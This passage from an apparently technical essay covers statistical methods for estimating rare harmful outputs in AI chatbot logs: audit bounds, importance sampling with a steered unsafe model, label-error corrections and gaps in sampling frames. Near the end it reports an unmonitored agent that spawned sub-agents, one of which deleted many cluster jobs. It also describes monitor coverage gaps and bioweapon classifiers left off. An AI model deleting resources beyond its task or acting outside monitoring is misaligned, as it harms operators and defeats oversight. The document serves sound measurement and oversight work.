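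In 1973 Robert Kaplan traced the poor intervals to the mixture of many correct items and a few wrong ones. The usual interval assumes that the estimation error, divided by the estimated standard error, roughly follows a normal or t distribution, and Kaplan observed that this may not hold for such a mixture. Berger, Chiodini and Zenga, in *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, add that Kaplan found the estimate and its standard error to be correlated. A sample with too few errors underestimates both the total error and the standard error, so the interval is narrowest when the estimate is furthest below the true total.

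John Neter and James Loebbecke measured the effect in 1975. They built four test populations from real audits and varied the share of items in error from 0.5% to 30%. They drew 600 samples of 100 items from each and checked how often a nominal 95.4% interval contained the true total. With the difference estimator, coverage was between 21% and 31% at an error rate of 0.5%, and between 30% and 42% at 1%. At 30%, it ranged from 75% to 96%. In the two populations where every error was an overstatement, nearly all the intervals that missed the true total did so because their upper limit on the error was too low.

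The difference estimator itself was accurate. At an error rate of 0.5%, its typical error was 0.1% to 1.1% of the total value of the accounts. The method that ignored the ledger had typical errors of 18% to 36%, yet its intervals contained the true value 82% to 94% of the time.

Monetary-unit sampling, which is PPS sampling with dollars as the size measure, did not solve the problem. In one of the four populations, its coverage was 17.5% at an error rate of 0.5% and 49.7% at 1%.

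Peter Frost and Hirokuni Tamura later calculated how often the true total exceeds the upper end of a 95% interval, assuming that all errors are overstatements of widely varying size. The panel reproduces their results. This failure should happen 2.5% of the time, but it happened 14.4% of the time for a sample of 800 with a 1% error rate and 14.0% of the time for a sample of 50 with a 16% error rate. Both samples contain eight errors on average. With one expected error the failure rate was about 48%, and even with 128 it was 4.5%. The failure rate therefore depends much more on the expected number of errors than on the number of items examined. In the running example, 9,000 labels on unflagged conversations yield an average of 0.09 missed harms.

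### The Stringer bound

Stringer's solution, which he developed with Frederick Stephan of Princeton, gives an upper bound even when the sample contains no errors. It uses monetary-unit sampling and assumes that errors are overstatements of at most the recorded amount. Each sampled item has a taint, the fraction of its recorded amount that is wrong. Let uₖ be the exact 95% upper bound on an error rate when a sample of n contains k errors, and order the taints from largest to smallest as t₁, t₂ and so on. The bound on the total error is

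recorded total × [ u₀ + (u₁ − u₀)t₁ + (u₂ − u₁)t₂ + … ].

Suppose an auditor samples 100 dollars from a ledger of $10 million and finds two errors, with taints of 0.5 and 0.1. The estimated error is 0.6% of the total, or $60,000. The first three exact bounds are 2.95%, 4.66% and 6.16%, so the Stringer bound is

2.95% + 0.5 × 1.71% + 0.1 × 1.50% ≈ 3.95%,

or about $395,000. If the sample had contained no errors, the bound would have been about $295,000, as the rule of three implies.

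The panel reported strong evidence from simulations that the bound's coverage is at least 95%, but no proof or intuitive explanation of the formula. Mathematicians later proved that the bound is conservative in large samples. Because a conservative bound can be far above the true error, it can lead an auditor to reject accurate accounts and order more work.

The alternatives auditors tried help less when a sample contains no errors. The multinomial bound of Fienberg, Neter and Leitch is much tighter than Stringer's when there are errors, but equals the exact zero-event bound when there are none. Berger and colleagues propose a bound that adapts to the skewness of the data, but an auditor cannot compute it for a sample without errors. Bayesian bounds can be lower, but at least one is sensitive to the auditor's prior assumptions about errors.

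For a yes/no harm label in a uniform sample, every taint is 0 or 1, and the Stringer bound equals the ordinary exact bound. It could improve on that bound if reviewers graded harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stringer bound does not carry over to sampling by risk score, because it requires that no taint exceed 1. In an audit, this holds because an overstatement cannot exceed the recorded amount. But a harmful output adds 1 to the total however low its risk score, so its taint can exceed 1.

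### Bounds that allow the auditor to stop at any time

The exact bounds above assume that the auditor chose the number of labels in advance. An auditor may instead want to stop once the bound is low enough, or label more outputs if the result is unclear. Each time the auditor checks a fixed-sample bound, a sample with unusually few harmful outputs can make it too low, so repeated checks raise the chance of a false assurance above 5%.

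A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one computed after each label, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The auditor can stop at any point, for any reason, and report the latest interval. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows how to construct such sequences when some items are more likely to be sampled than others.

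An auditor wants to estimate m, the misstated share of a company's recorded money. Item i holds a known share vᵢ of the money, and an unknown fraction fᵢ of its amount is misstated. The auditor draws items one at a time without replacement. An item drawn with probability q gives the value Z = vf/q. On average, Z equals the misstated share that remains in the undrawn items, for the same reason that the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator is unbiased.

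Now imagine a separate gambler for each possible value of m, who starts with $1 and bets that this value is wrong. Let R be the misstatement that would remain if the value were right, which is the value minus what the auditor has already found. After each draw, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(Z − R),

where the gambler chooses the stake λ before the draw and can never go into debt. If the proposed value is right, Z averages R, so every bet is fair. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then gives the gambler at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor discards every value whose gambler has reached $20, and the remaining values form the interval.

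This holds however the stakes and sampling probabilities are chosen, as long as both depend only on earlier results. Good stakes narrow the interval faster. Shekhar and colleagues set them from the average and spread of past payoffs. They also use bounds that are certain, since the true total cannot be less than the misstatement already found or more than that amount plus all the money not yet examined.

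The rule of three is a special case of this betting method. Suppose that for each possible missed-harm rate p, a gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly stakes everything on the next unflagged conversation being harmless. If the odds are fair for a rate of p, each harmless conversation multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1/(1 − p), so it reaches $20 when (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/n. The first missed harm leaves every gambler who hasn't yet reached $20 with nothing, so the upper bound can't fall any further.

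A gambler who stakes only half the money keeps the other half when a missed harm turns up, but takes twice as long to reach $20. The bound after 9,000 harmless labels is then about 6/n, or 6,660 missed harms instead of 3,330. If one of the 9,000 outputs is harmful, the bound is about 8,200. An exact bound with a fixed sample size is lower, at 5,270, because it does not allow labelling to stop at any time.

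Betting is still far better for rare harms than some other methods that are valid at any sample size. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, uses only the fact that each label lies between 0 and 1. After 9,000 harmless labels, its upper bound would be about 129,000 missed harms, even with a fixed sample size.

### Risk-limiting financial audits

In a risk-limiting audit, election officials check an announced result by examining randomly sampled ballots until the evidence is strong enough. Shekhar and colleagues adapt the idea to financial accounts. Their auditor keeps drawing items until the interval for the misstated share is narrower than a chosen width. In a variant, the auditor tests a claim that the share is below some limit and rejects it once the whole interval lies above the limit. Reviewers can work in batches, which would suit a team that labels conversations.

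An auditor who has only the recorded amounts samples items in proportion to them. If an AI system also predicts the fraction of each amount that is misstated, the auditor can sample in proportion to the amount times the prediction, but only if every prediction is guaranteed to be within a known percentage of the truth. This guarantee limits how large a payoff can be, and therefore how much a gambler can safely stake. No chatbot judge could offer it, because when a judge misses a harm, its prediction is near zero and the true value is 1.

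Without the guarantee, Shekhar and colleagues leave the sampling probabilities unchanged and use the predictions to reduce noise. They add to each Z a multiple of the difference between the drawn item's prediction and the average prediction expected from that draw. This difference averages zero, so the bets remain fair. They estimate the best multiple from earlier draws, much as one estimates λ for a tuned difference estimator, and it shrinks towards zero if the predictions are useless.

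In simulations with a target width of 5% of the total money, sampling by amount needed far fewer items than uniform sampling. Uniform sampling without the non-probabilistic limits had to examine every item. Using predictions that were within 10% of the truth to choose items reduced the work further. In tests on house sale records with artificial errors added, the noise-reduction method helped more when its predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the truth than when the correlation was 0.71.

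These tests used populations of a few hundred items and a wide target interval. In the running example, an interval 5% wide would span 500,000 conversations. The guarantee also holds for rare harms, but the savings in human review may not, because the predictions reduce noise only if they are related to the errors that matter. As with the difference estimator, the judge's flags stop helping once people have read every flagged conversation.

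### Sampling from the model

An auditor with access to the model can generate new replies instead of looking for harmful ones in the log. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, about 95% of ordinary samples of 500 replies contain no harmful reply.

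Their method, importance sampling, draws replies from a deliberately unsafe variant of the model. If the variant produces reply x with probability q(x) and the original with probability p(x), a harmful reply counts as p(x)/q(x) and a harmless one as zero. The average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's harm probability. This is the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator applied to the set of possible replies instead of the log.

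The researchers make the variant by adding a multiple of the average difference between the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples as the model generates text. If the variant differs too much from the original, the weights become very uneven, so the researchers blend its word probabilities with the original's and can switch back to the original after the first few words. They use a tenth of the prompts to choose the multiple, the blend and the switching point.

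The main test used 313 harmful requests and five fairly small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply, but 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer when it gave 10,000 random replies to each. Importance sampling generally matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary replies with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples.

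The evidence is weakest for the rarest harms. At a true probability of 1 in 10,000, a benchmark of 10,000 ordinary replies is as noisy as the uniform sample of 10,000 conversations, and often contains no harmful reply. The comparison left out requests for which the benchmark was zero. Importance sampling can also fail in the same way as a sample of the log. If the original model gives a kind of harmful reply that the variant almost never produces, most samples will miss it, and in those samples both the estimate and its estimated error will be too small.

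Other researchers try to estimate even lower probabilities. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies how often a random input makes a particular word or word fragment the model's top choice. A successor, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), targets probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It breaks the rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities, so nine steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each would give 1 in a billion. However, a single output word is much easier to define than a harmful conversation.

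All these methods depend on the choice of prompts. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, the estimated probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of giving a harmful response rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the most harmful of 25 rewordings. A low probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence that harm will be rare when users ask in their own words.

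An auditor could take a random sample of prompts from the log, estimate each one's probability of harm, and weight each estimate by the inverse of the prompt's sampling probability. The sum of the weighted estimates would estimate how many harmful replies the model would give on average if it answered the whole log again. In the running example, if that average were 1,000 and the replies were independent, the actual count would typically differ from it by no more than about 32.

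How much this improves the estimate depends on how the risk is spread across prompts. If every prompt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful reply, a few prompts would be enough. If 1,000 prompts always produced harmful replies and the others never did, a uniform sample of prompts would be no more precise than a uniform sample of conversations. The auditor would also need the model's weights. The experiments covered only single replies from models that do not reason before answering, so the auditor would also need a way to handle long conversations.

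## Errors in the labels

The intervals in the last section account for sampling error but are calculated as if every reference label were correct. Reviewers make mistakes, and labeling more records does not make those mistakes cancel out.

Suppose a reviewer would give record i the label ỹᵢ, which may differ from the true yᵢ. The expected value of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is then Σ ỹᵢ, the number of records that reviewers would call harmful. The difference estimator has the same expected value, because the proof that it is unbiased also holds for any fixed set of labels.

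If a language model supplies the reference labels, its errors carry over into both estimates. In the extreme case, the judge itself supplies those labels, and every correction is zero. If the judge and the labeling model are merely related, they are likely to share some mistakes, which the correction would also leave in place.

### Why false positives matter most

Let h be the true harmful-output rate, r the labeler's recall (the share of harmful records that it labels harmful) and e its false-positive rate (the share of harmless records that it labels harmful). The measured rate is

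m = r × h + e × (1 − h).

Dividing by h and subtracting 1 gives the relative error:

e/h − (1 − r + e).

Missed harms can lower the measured rate by at most 100%, but the term e/h grows without limit as harm becomes rarer. The table shows the measured rate divided by the true rate for a labeler with 90% recall.

| True rate | False-positive rate 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
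| 1 in 100 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.9 | 1.90 | 1.00 |

Dobi and colleagues use the middle entry of the first column to explain why Pinterest writes its labeling prompts to minimise false positives, subject to a minimum recall. At a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false and roughly doubles the measured rate. When prevalence rises suddenly, Pinterest's staff rerun the labeling on the same items and send the violations that affect the estimate most to policy experts before accepting the rise as real.

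The same arithmetic applies to the production rates for GPT-5.4, whose replies were graded by another OpenAI model. If that grader wrongly marked 1 harmless reply in 100,000 as unsafe on self-harm, false positives would make up about 27% of the measured rate of 3.7 per 100,000.

Low recall can still cause a large undercount. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring customer-facing transaction agents found only about a fifth of their defects. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the true rate could be between 29% and 56%, depending on its exact recall and false-positive rate. This range is rough because the study measured recall on types of defect instead of individual replies.

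### One mistake in 10,000

In the running example, people read all 1,000 flagged conversations and 9,000 of the others. Suppose they recognise every harmful conversation but wrongly label 1 in 10,000 harmless ones as harmful. The 9,000 unflagged conversations they read then produce 0.9 false positives on average. Each of these counts for about 1,111 conversations, so the errors raise the average estimate from 1,000 harmful conversations to about 2,000. The standard error rises from 333 to about 1,105.

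Changing the sampling design would not remove the bias, because every unbiased design estimates the number of conversations in the log that the reviewers would call harmful, which is about 2,000. A second reading would take little work, because the reviewers call only about one of the 9,000 unflagged conversations harmful, and the auditor can ask several experts to reread it.

If experts overturn all the false verdicts, e falls to zero and the measured rate becomes r × h. If reviewers then miss 10% of harms, the estimate is 10% too low, which is usually a much smaller error than doubling it. But experts may not always find these cases easy, since Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's false positives are rarely innocuous and are typically close to the policy line.

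### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An auditor who knows r and e can solve the formula for the true rate:

h = (m − e) / (r − e).

Rogan and Gladen set out this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Suppose a labeler has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, and the measured rate is 1.9 in 10,000. The corrected rate is

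(0.00019 − 0.0001) / (0.9 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000, as in the running example.

It is hard to estimate e accurately enough, because the auditor is again trying to count a very rare event in a small sample. If experts check 10,000 harmless records, they should expect to find one false positive, so the estimate's standard error is as large as e itself. For the log of 10 million conversations, this alone gives the corrected total a standard error of about 1,100.

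*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing the expert labels between positive and negative cases to make the confidence interval as short as possible. When harm is rare, most of the labels should go to harmless records. Pinterest bases the size of its validation budgets on harmless records for the same reason.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) illustrates the problem with a more common outcome. Its classifier labelled pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper as similar or dissimilar. In tests it correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and mislabelled 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, so r was 87.1% and e was 3.2%. Correction would reduce a measured rate of 10% to 8.1%, and 5% to about 2.2%. Any measured rate below 3.2% would become negative, and the researchers set such results to zero. But with only three errors in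 94 pairs, e could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 9%, so a measured rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate from zero to about 5%.

The correction also fails if the labeler flags no outputs as harmful, as happened in one part of the data in *Catching One in Five*. The numerator is then zero or negative whatever the true rate is, so zero flags from a labeler with low recall are almost no evidence of safety.

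Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the estimated false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change it wants to detect. At a measured rate of 1 in 10,000, the first threshold is a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing that a labeler's rate is below this threshold would take about 300,000 harmless records with no false positives.

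If experts have labeled a random sample of the log, the difference estimator can use their labels directly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that this gives a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large uniform samples. The Rogan–Gladen correction is therefore mainly useful when r and e come from another source, such as an earlier audit, but those values may be wrong for the present log.

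### Error rates that vary with risk

Labelers make more mistakes on some records than on others. Suppose a log contains 10,000 borderline but harmless conversations, and the labeler wrongly calls 5% of them harmful. It makes the same mistake on only 1 in 100,000 of the roughly 10 million other harmless conversations. It would then wrongly label about 500 borderline conversations and 100 others as harmful, for an overall false-positive rate of about 6 in 100,000.

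Test sets often contain many difficult cases. If half the harmless conversations in a test set were borderline, the labeler's false-positive rate there would be about 2.5%, about 400 times the rate in the log, and correcting with that rate would push the estimate far below zero. If the test set had no borderline cases, correcting with its rate would remove only about 100 of the 600 spurious harms.

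Dobi and colleagues avoid both errors by drawing the validation records at random from the daily sample and weighting them by the same inverse probabilities. The formula for m still holds when error rates vary, as long as r and e are averages over the records being counted. At Pinterest, r and e are averages over views, because a mistake on a popular post affects more views. An auditor counting conversations would need to average over conversations instead.

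A judge's error rates can also differ between models, as in the earlier comparison of versions A and B. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests the effect of measuring a judge's error rates on one model and reusing them for another. The resulting bias grows as r − e shrinks. On biology questions, r − e for the judge Mistral Large was 0.09 when it graded Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 when it graded Qwen 2.5 7B. Reusing error rates in these tests could make the better model appear worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. In simulations, prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model produced intervals that contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

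Fiedler's recommended check on the judge, reporting r − e, is too lenient for rare harms. A judge with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 has an r − e of almost 0.9, but if harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 outputs, the measured rate is about 11 times the true rate.

### Two-phase labelling

An auditor can have a model label many records and have people check a random subset of them, instead of correcting for label errors with fixed error rates. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes the case where the model rates every record, which gives the difference estimator again. The design is also useful when the model is too expensive to run on the whole log.

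Let πᵢ be the chance that record i enters the model's sample, ŷᵢ the model's label, and sᵢ the chance that a person then checks it. The estimator is

estimated T = (sum of ŷᵢ/πᵢ over the model's sample) + (sum of (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(πᵢsᵢ) over the checked records).

For any given first sample, the second sum is an unbiased estimate of the model's weighted errors. Adding it to the first sum gives, on average, the estimate the auditor would have got if people had labeled every record in that sample.

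In the running example, suppose a stronger model detects 90 of the 100 harms that the original judge missed, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. It classifies 500,000 of the unflagged conversations and marks about 55 as harmful. People then label 10,000 conversations: those 55, the 1,000 that the original judge flagged, and a random sample of the rest. If their labels are correct, the standard error is about 113, compared with 333 without the stronger model. Running the stronger model on the entire log would only reduce the standard error to about 112, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the ten harms that both models miss.

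Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, used this kind of correction to test software that removes signs of race from police reports before prosecutors read them. A language model looked for details the software had failed to remove. Because the model might miss the same details as the software, people also labeled a small stratified random sample, and the researchers used those labels to correct the model's total. They estimated that 3.3% of the documents still contained a detail that California law requires prosecutors to remove.

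People's labels may need correcting too. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a third level of labeling, in which experts adjudicate a random sample of the items that ordinary reviewers have labeled. The experts' labels are used to correct the reviewers' labels, which in turn are used to correct the model's.

Chew and Williams simulated 50,000 records, of which about 43% were positive. Two reviewers labeled a tenth of the records, and experts settled the labels for between a tenth and a quarter of those. When the researchers treated the reviewers' combined verdict as the truth, nominal 95% intervals covered the true prevalence 82%, 57% and 43% of the time in three increasingly difficult scenarios. Intervals from the three-level method covered it 94% to 95% of the time.

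The combined verdict's average bias was less than one percentage point in every scenario, and its typical error was smaller than the three-level method's in the two harder ones. Its main fault was that its intervals were much too narrow. The reviewers' mistakes probably pushed the estimate up in some runs and down in others, and the intervals did not allow for this variation.

The three-level method's typical error was 19% and 12% lower than with the experts' labels alone in the two easier scenarios, and almost the same in the hardest. Chew and Williams also tested the method on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments, estimating how personal attacks related to whether the writer had logged in. Intervals based on the reviewers' combined verdict never included the target value, while intervals from the three-level method included it in 97.5% of runs. The target came from a separate panel of crowdworkers,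 so the test measures how well the method recovers that panel's verdicts.

Experts must have some chance of seeing records on which the reviewers agree. If they settle only disagreements, no one will correct a harm that every reviewer missed. Sampling the agreed records adds considerable variance when harm is rare. In the running example, suppose experts read every flagged conversation, every unflagged one that a reviewer calls harmful, and a random tenth of the rest. If reviewers miss 10% of the unflagged harms, the standard error rises from 333 to about 460, because each missed harm now has a weight of about 11,110.

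### Using bounds on the error rates

If an auditor can give only a range for r and for e, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a range for the true rate. The lower end uses the highest plausible r and e, and the upper end uses the lowest.

The judge in the running example flags 1,000 conversations. If its recall is between 80% and 95% and its false-positive rate is at most 2 in 100,000, the log contains between about 840 and 1,250 harmful conversations. If its false-positive rate could be as high as 1 in 10,000, all the flags could be false and the lower end of the range is zero. Having people read all 1,000 flagged conversations removes the uncertainty about false positives. They would find 900 harmful ones, so the total would be 900 divided by the recall, or between about 950 and 1,125.

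The constrained maximum-likelihood method of Shen and colleagues combines such bounds with human labels. Each record labeled by both a person and the judge falls into one of four groups, with probabilities h × r, h × (1 − r), (1 − h) × e and (1 − h) × (1 − e). A record labeled only by the judge is positive with probability m. The method finds the values of h, r and e that make the observed counts most probable, subject to the bounds on r and e. Without bounds, it has the same variance in large samples as the tuned difference estimator.

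The bounds can come from outside evidence, but Shen and colleagues use the human labels to calculate 75% credible intervals, ranges that contain the error rate with 75% probability under a Bayesian model. These ranges are fairly narrow, and either one will often exclude the true value.

They tested the method on toxic online comments, where they estimated a small classifier's error rate, and on replies from Alpaca-7B, where they estimated the share of unsafe replies. The gains in mean squared error mentioned earlier come from these tests. Their theory covers fixed values of r and e instead of ranges, and does not account for using the same labels both to set the bounds and to fit the model.

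According to the theory, when harms are rare, a small mistake in the assumed e causes far more bias than an equal mistake in the assumed r. The ratio is (1 − h)/h, which is almost 10,000 at a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. The bias does not shrink as the sample grows, so with enough labels the method without bounds becomes more accurate.

### When reviewers disagree

All these corrections assume that somebody can supply the correct label. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a language model labeled the same prompt-reply pairs. One person marked 161 pairs as harmful, the other marked 103, and the model marked 163. An auditor who relied on the first person would report a rate 56% higher than one who relied on the second. A confidence interval based on either person's labels would not account for that difference.

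Specialists also disagree. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide were desirable.

Dropping disputed cases can bias the rate. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of language models for harms to disabled people, reviewers' agreement on whether replies were harmful averaged 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The harm rate was 17.5% among the replies they agreed on. An additional reviewer then judged 57 of the disputed replies harmful and 86 safe, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%.

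Majority votes help if reviewers make different mistakes. On one of Pinterest's expert-labeled test sets, the majority vote of three reviewers had a recall 3.3 percentage points higher than a single reviewer's and a false-positive rate 1.9 points lower, so the single reviewer's false-positive rate was at least 1.9%. In a log where 1 record in 10,000 is harmful, a 1.9% rate would produce 190 false positives for every harmful record. The rate on ordinary traffic is probably much lower, because test sets tend to contain harder cases. Majority voting failed in Chew and Williams's tests because reviewers made the same mistakes.

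Outsiders rarely get to examine the labeling. According to Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019), the advisory group that assessed the company's published enforcement metrics was not responsible for auditing its data labeling.

### When the definition changes

Some disagreement between labels comes from how the harm is defined. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, had GPT-5.4 label 392 test conversations under six definitions of each kind of harm and compared these labels with those of human reviewers. For hate speech, any two sets of labels differed on only 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000. For non-violent crime, which can range from copyright infringement to making drugs, they differed on 209 to 587 per 1,000.

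Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, propose replacing short definitions with documents that can run to hundreds of lines and settle many borderline cases. Three people who read the long definition of non-violent crime did not all agree on the user's intent in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three language models that read the same document. On ordinary ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, the long definitions reduced disagreement between leading models to under 3 per 1,000.

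Even so, a disagreement rate of 1 per 1,000 is ten times the harmful-output rate in the running example. The models may also agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement does not show that e is low enough to count rare harms.

When a company revises its definition of harmful output, the measured rate can change even if the chatbot has not. OpenAI warns that its estimates of distress among users may change substantially as it refines its categories, and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. Pinterest keeps a version number for each policy and labeling prompt, and periodically relabels old samples under the new rules.

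Relabeling an old sample may not be enough when harm is rare. Suppose a new definition adds 500 conversations to the 1,000 harmful ones in the running example, and the judge flagged none of them. An old sample of 9,000 unflagged conversations would have about a 64% chance of containing none of the 500, and relabeling it would then make the revision appear to have made no difference. The auditor would do better to rescore the old log with a judge that uses the new definition, then draw a fresh sample to check the new scores.

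## Conversations missing from the log

The estimates so far cover only the conversations in the sampling frame, the list from which the auditor draws the sample. Some conversations are not on that list because the company does not store them, deletes them at a user's request or keeps them in another system. The estimates leave out any harm in those conversations, and labeling more conversations from the list does not correct this.

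### Why weighting does not help

Weighting can correct for a small chance of selection but not for a zero chance, because a conversation that can't be selected never gets a label to weight. On average, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate equals the number of harmful conversations in the frame, so it leaves out any that are missing from the log. The difference estimator has the same limit, because its correction uses labels from the same frame.

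Suppose that a share w of all conversations is missing, and that harm is k times as common among them as among the logged ones, where the rate is h. The true rate is

(1 − w) × h + w × k × h = h × [1 + w(k − 1)].

If 5% of conversations are missing and their harm rate is ten times that of the logged ones, the true rate is 1 + 0.05 × 9 = 1.45 times the measured rate. The table shows this ratio for other values.

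| Share missing | k = 0 | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.99 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.45 | 5.95 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.20 | 2.80 | 20.80 |

In the running example, the 10,000,000 logged conversations would be 95% of a total of about 10,526,000. The 526,000 missing conversations would include about 526 harmful ones, in addition to the 1,000 in the log. The standard error of 333 from reading every flagged conversation does not account for those 526, and even reading the whole log would not find them.

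If auditors know how many conversations took place, they often scale up the weights until they add up to that number. This gives about 1,053 harmful conversations instead of the true 1,526, because it assumes that harm is as common in the missing conversations as in the logged ones. Survey researchers often scale up the weights separately within groups, such as countries or subscription types. That works if the missing conversations resemble the logged ones in the same group, but it fails if users keep a conversation out of the log because of its content.

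Sometimes a company has scored a conversation that it did not keep. For example, a filter that checks replies as the chatbot writes them can save its flags without saving the text. If the judge had flagged 500 of the 526,000 missing conversations, its flag rate there would be about 9.5 times its rate in the log, which is some evidence about k. The auditor would have to assume that the judge is equally accurate on missing and logged conversations, because nobody can label the missing ones.

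### The worst case

An auditor who knows nothing about k can still say that somewhere between none and all of the missing conversations are harmful. The true rate then lies between

(1 − w) × h and (1 − w) × h + w.

Economists call these Manski bounds, after Charles Manski. They require no assumptions and can be useful when the outcome is common. For example, if 40% of logged users are satisfied and 5% of all users are missing from the log, between 38% and 43% of all users are satisfied.

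For a rare harm, even a small missing share makes the upper bound too high to be useful. With 5% missing in the running example, the range is 0.95 to about 501 in 10,000. Its width equals the missing share w, however many labels the auditor has. The upper end stays below twice the measured rate only if no more than about 1 conversation in 10,000 is missing.

The auditor can work out how large k, the ratio of the harmful-output rate in missing conversations to the rate in logged ones, would have to be to change the conclusion. If 5% of conversations are missing, k would have to be 21 for the true rate to be double the measured one. The auditor can then ask whether that is plausible for the particular conversations that are missing. It may be quite plausible for chats that users deleted on purpose, and much less so for chats lost in a server crash.

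### What companies leave out

Williams and colleagues left several kinds of traffic out of OpenAI's production rates, such as temporary chats, enterprise accounts and the API. Most of the exclusions follow the boundaries between products and privacy settings, but the team excluded conversations with file attachments because of a technical limitation in its processing pipeline. The team also studied only the Thinking models of the GPT-5 series.

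These exclusions probably do not all bias the estimated rate in the same direction. Somebody planning a crime has a reason to use a temporary chat, whereas employees using a company account may be more careful than the average user. Excluding API traffic could raise or lower the estimate, since that traffic includes both routine business software and products with few safeguards of their own. Without knowing the size of each group, an auditor cannot make even a rough correction.

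A very small inclusion probability is much better than none, as Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's AI use illustrates. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, quotes the sampling rates. For some internal API traffic in which models use tools, an automated monitor checks 0.2% of records. Each checked record stands for 500, so an estimate from them can be unbiased, although it would be very noisy. If ten incidents happened in that traffic, the sample would have about a 2% chance of including any of them. The monitor also checks a further 0.02% of all traffic, but not consistently, and an auditor can't weight records whose chances of selection varied in unknown ways.

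*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, describes an incident outside the sampling frame. Anthropic did not log the AI use of an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

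Frames also shrink over time as data is deleted. According to the same summary, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers who had arranged for it to keep none. This would bring those customers' conversations into the frame, but only if the auditor draws the sample within the 30 days.

### 133 million contractor exchanges

The same risk report disclosed a much larger gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, often poorly.

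A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of classifier flags, but the transcripts were still stored. An auditor sampling from all stored transcripts could therefore have selected these exchanges like any others, while one sampling only from flagged conversations could not have selected them.

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it filled the gap by running Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent in those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, in which contractors try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but did find a handful of conversations with possible dual uses.

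The review is more reassuring about the 62 than about the rest. Anthropic concedes that a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors, and such a job would have been good cover for asking real questions about weapons. If staff checked 30 of 378 transcripts and found nothing wrong, up to about 34 of the 378 could still be misuse, at 95% confidence.

The review The Next Web describes also covered only flagged transcripts, so it can't show how much the model missed. Even if a random sample of 9,000 unflagged exchanges had all been harmless, by the rule of three there could still be about 44,000 harmful ones among 133 million, which is a poor bound when one serious case matters. Anthropic argues that the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

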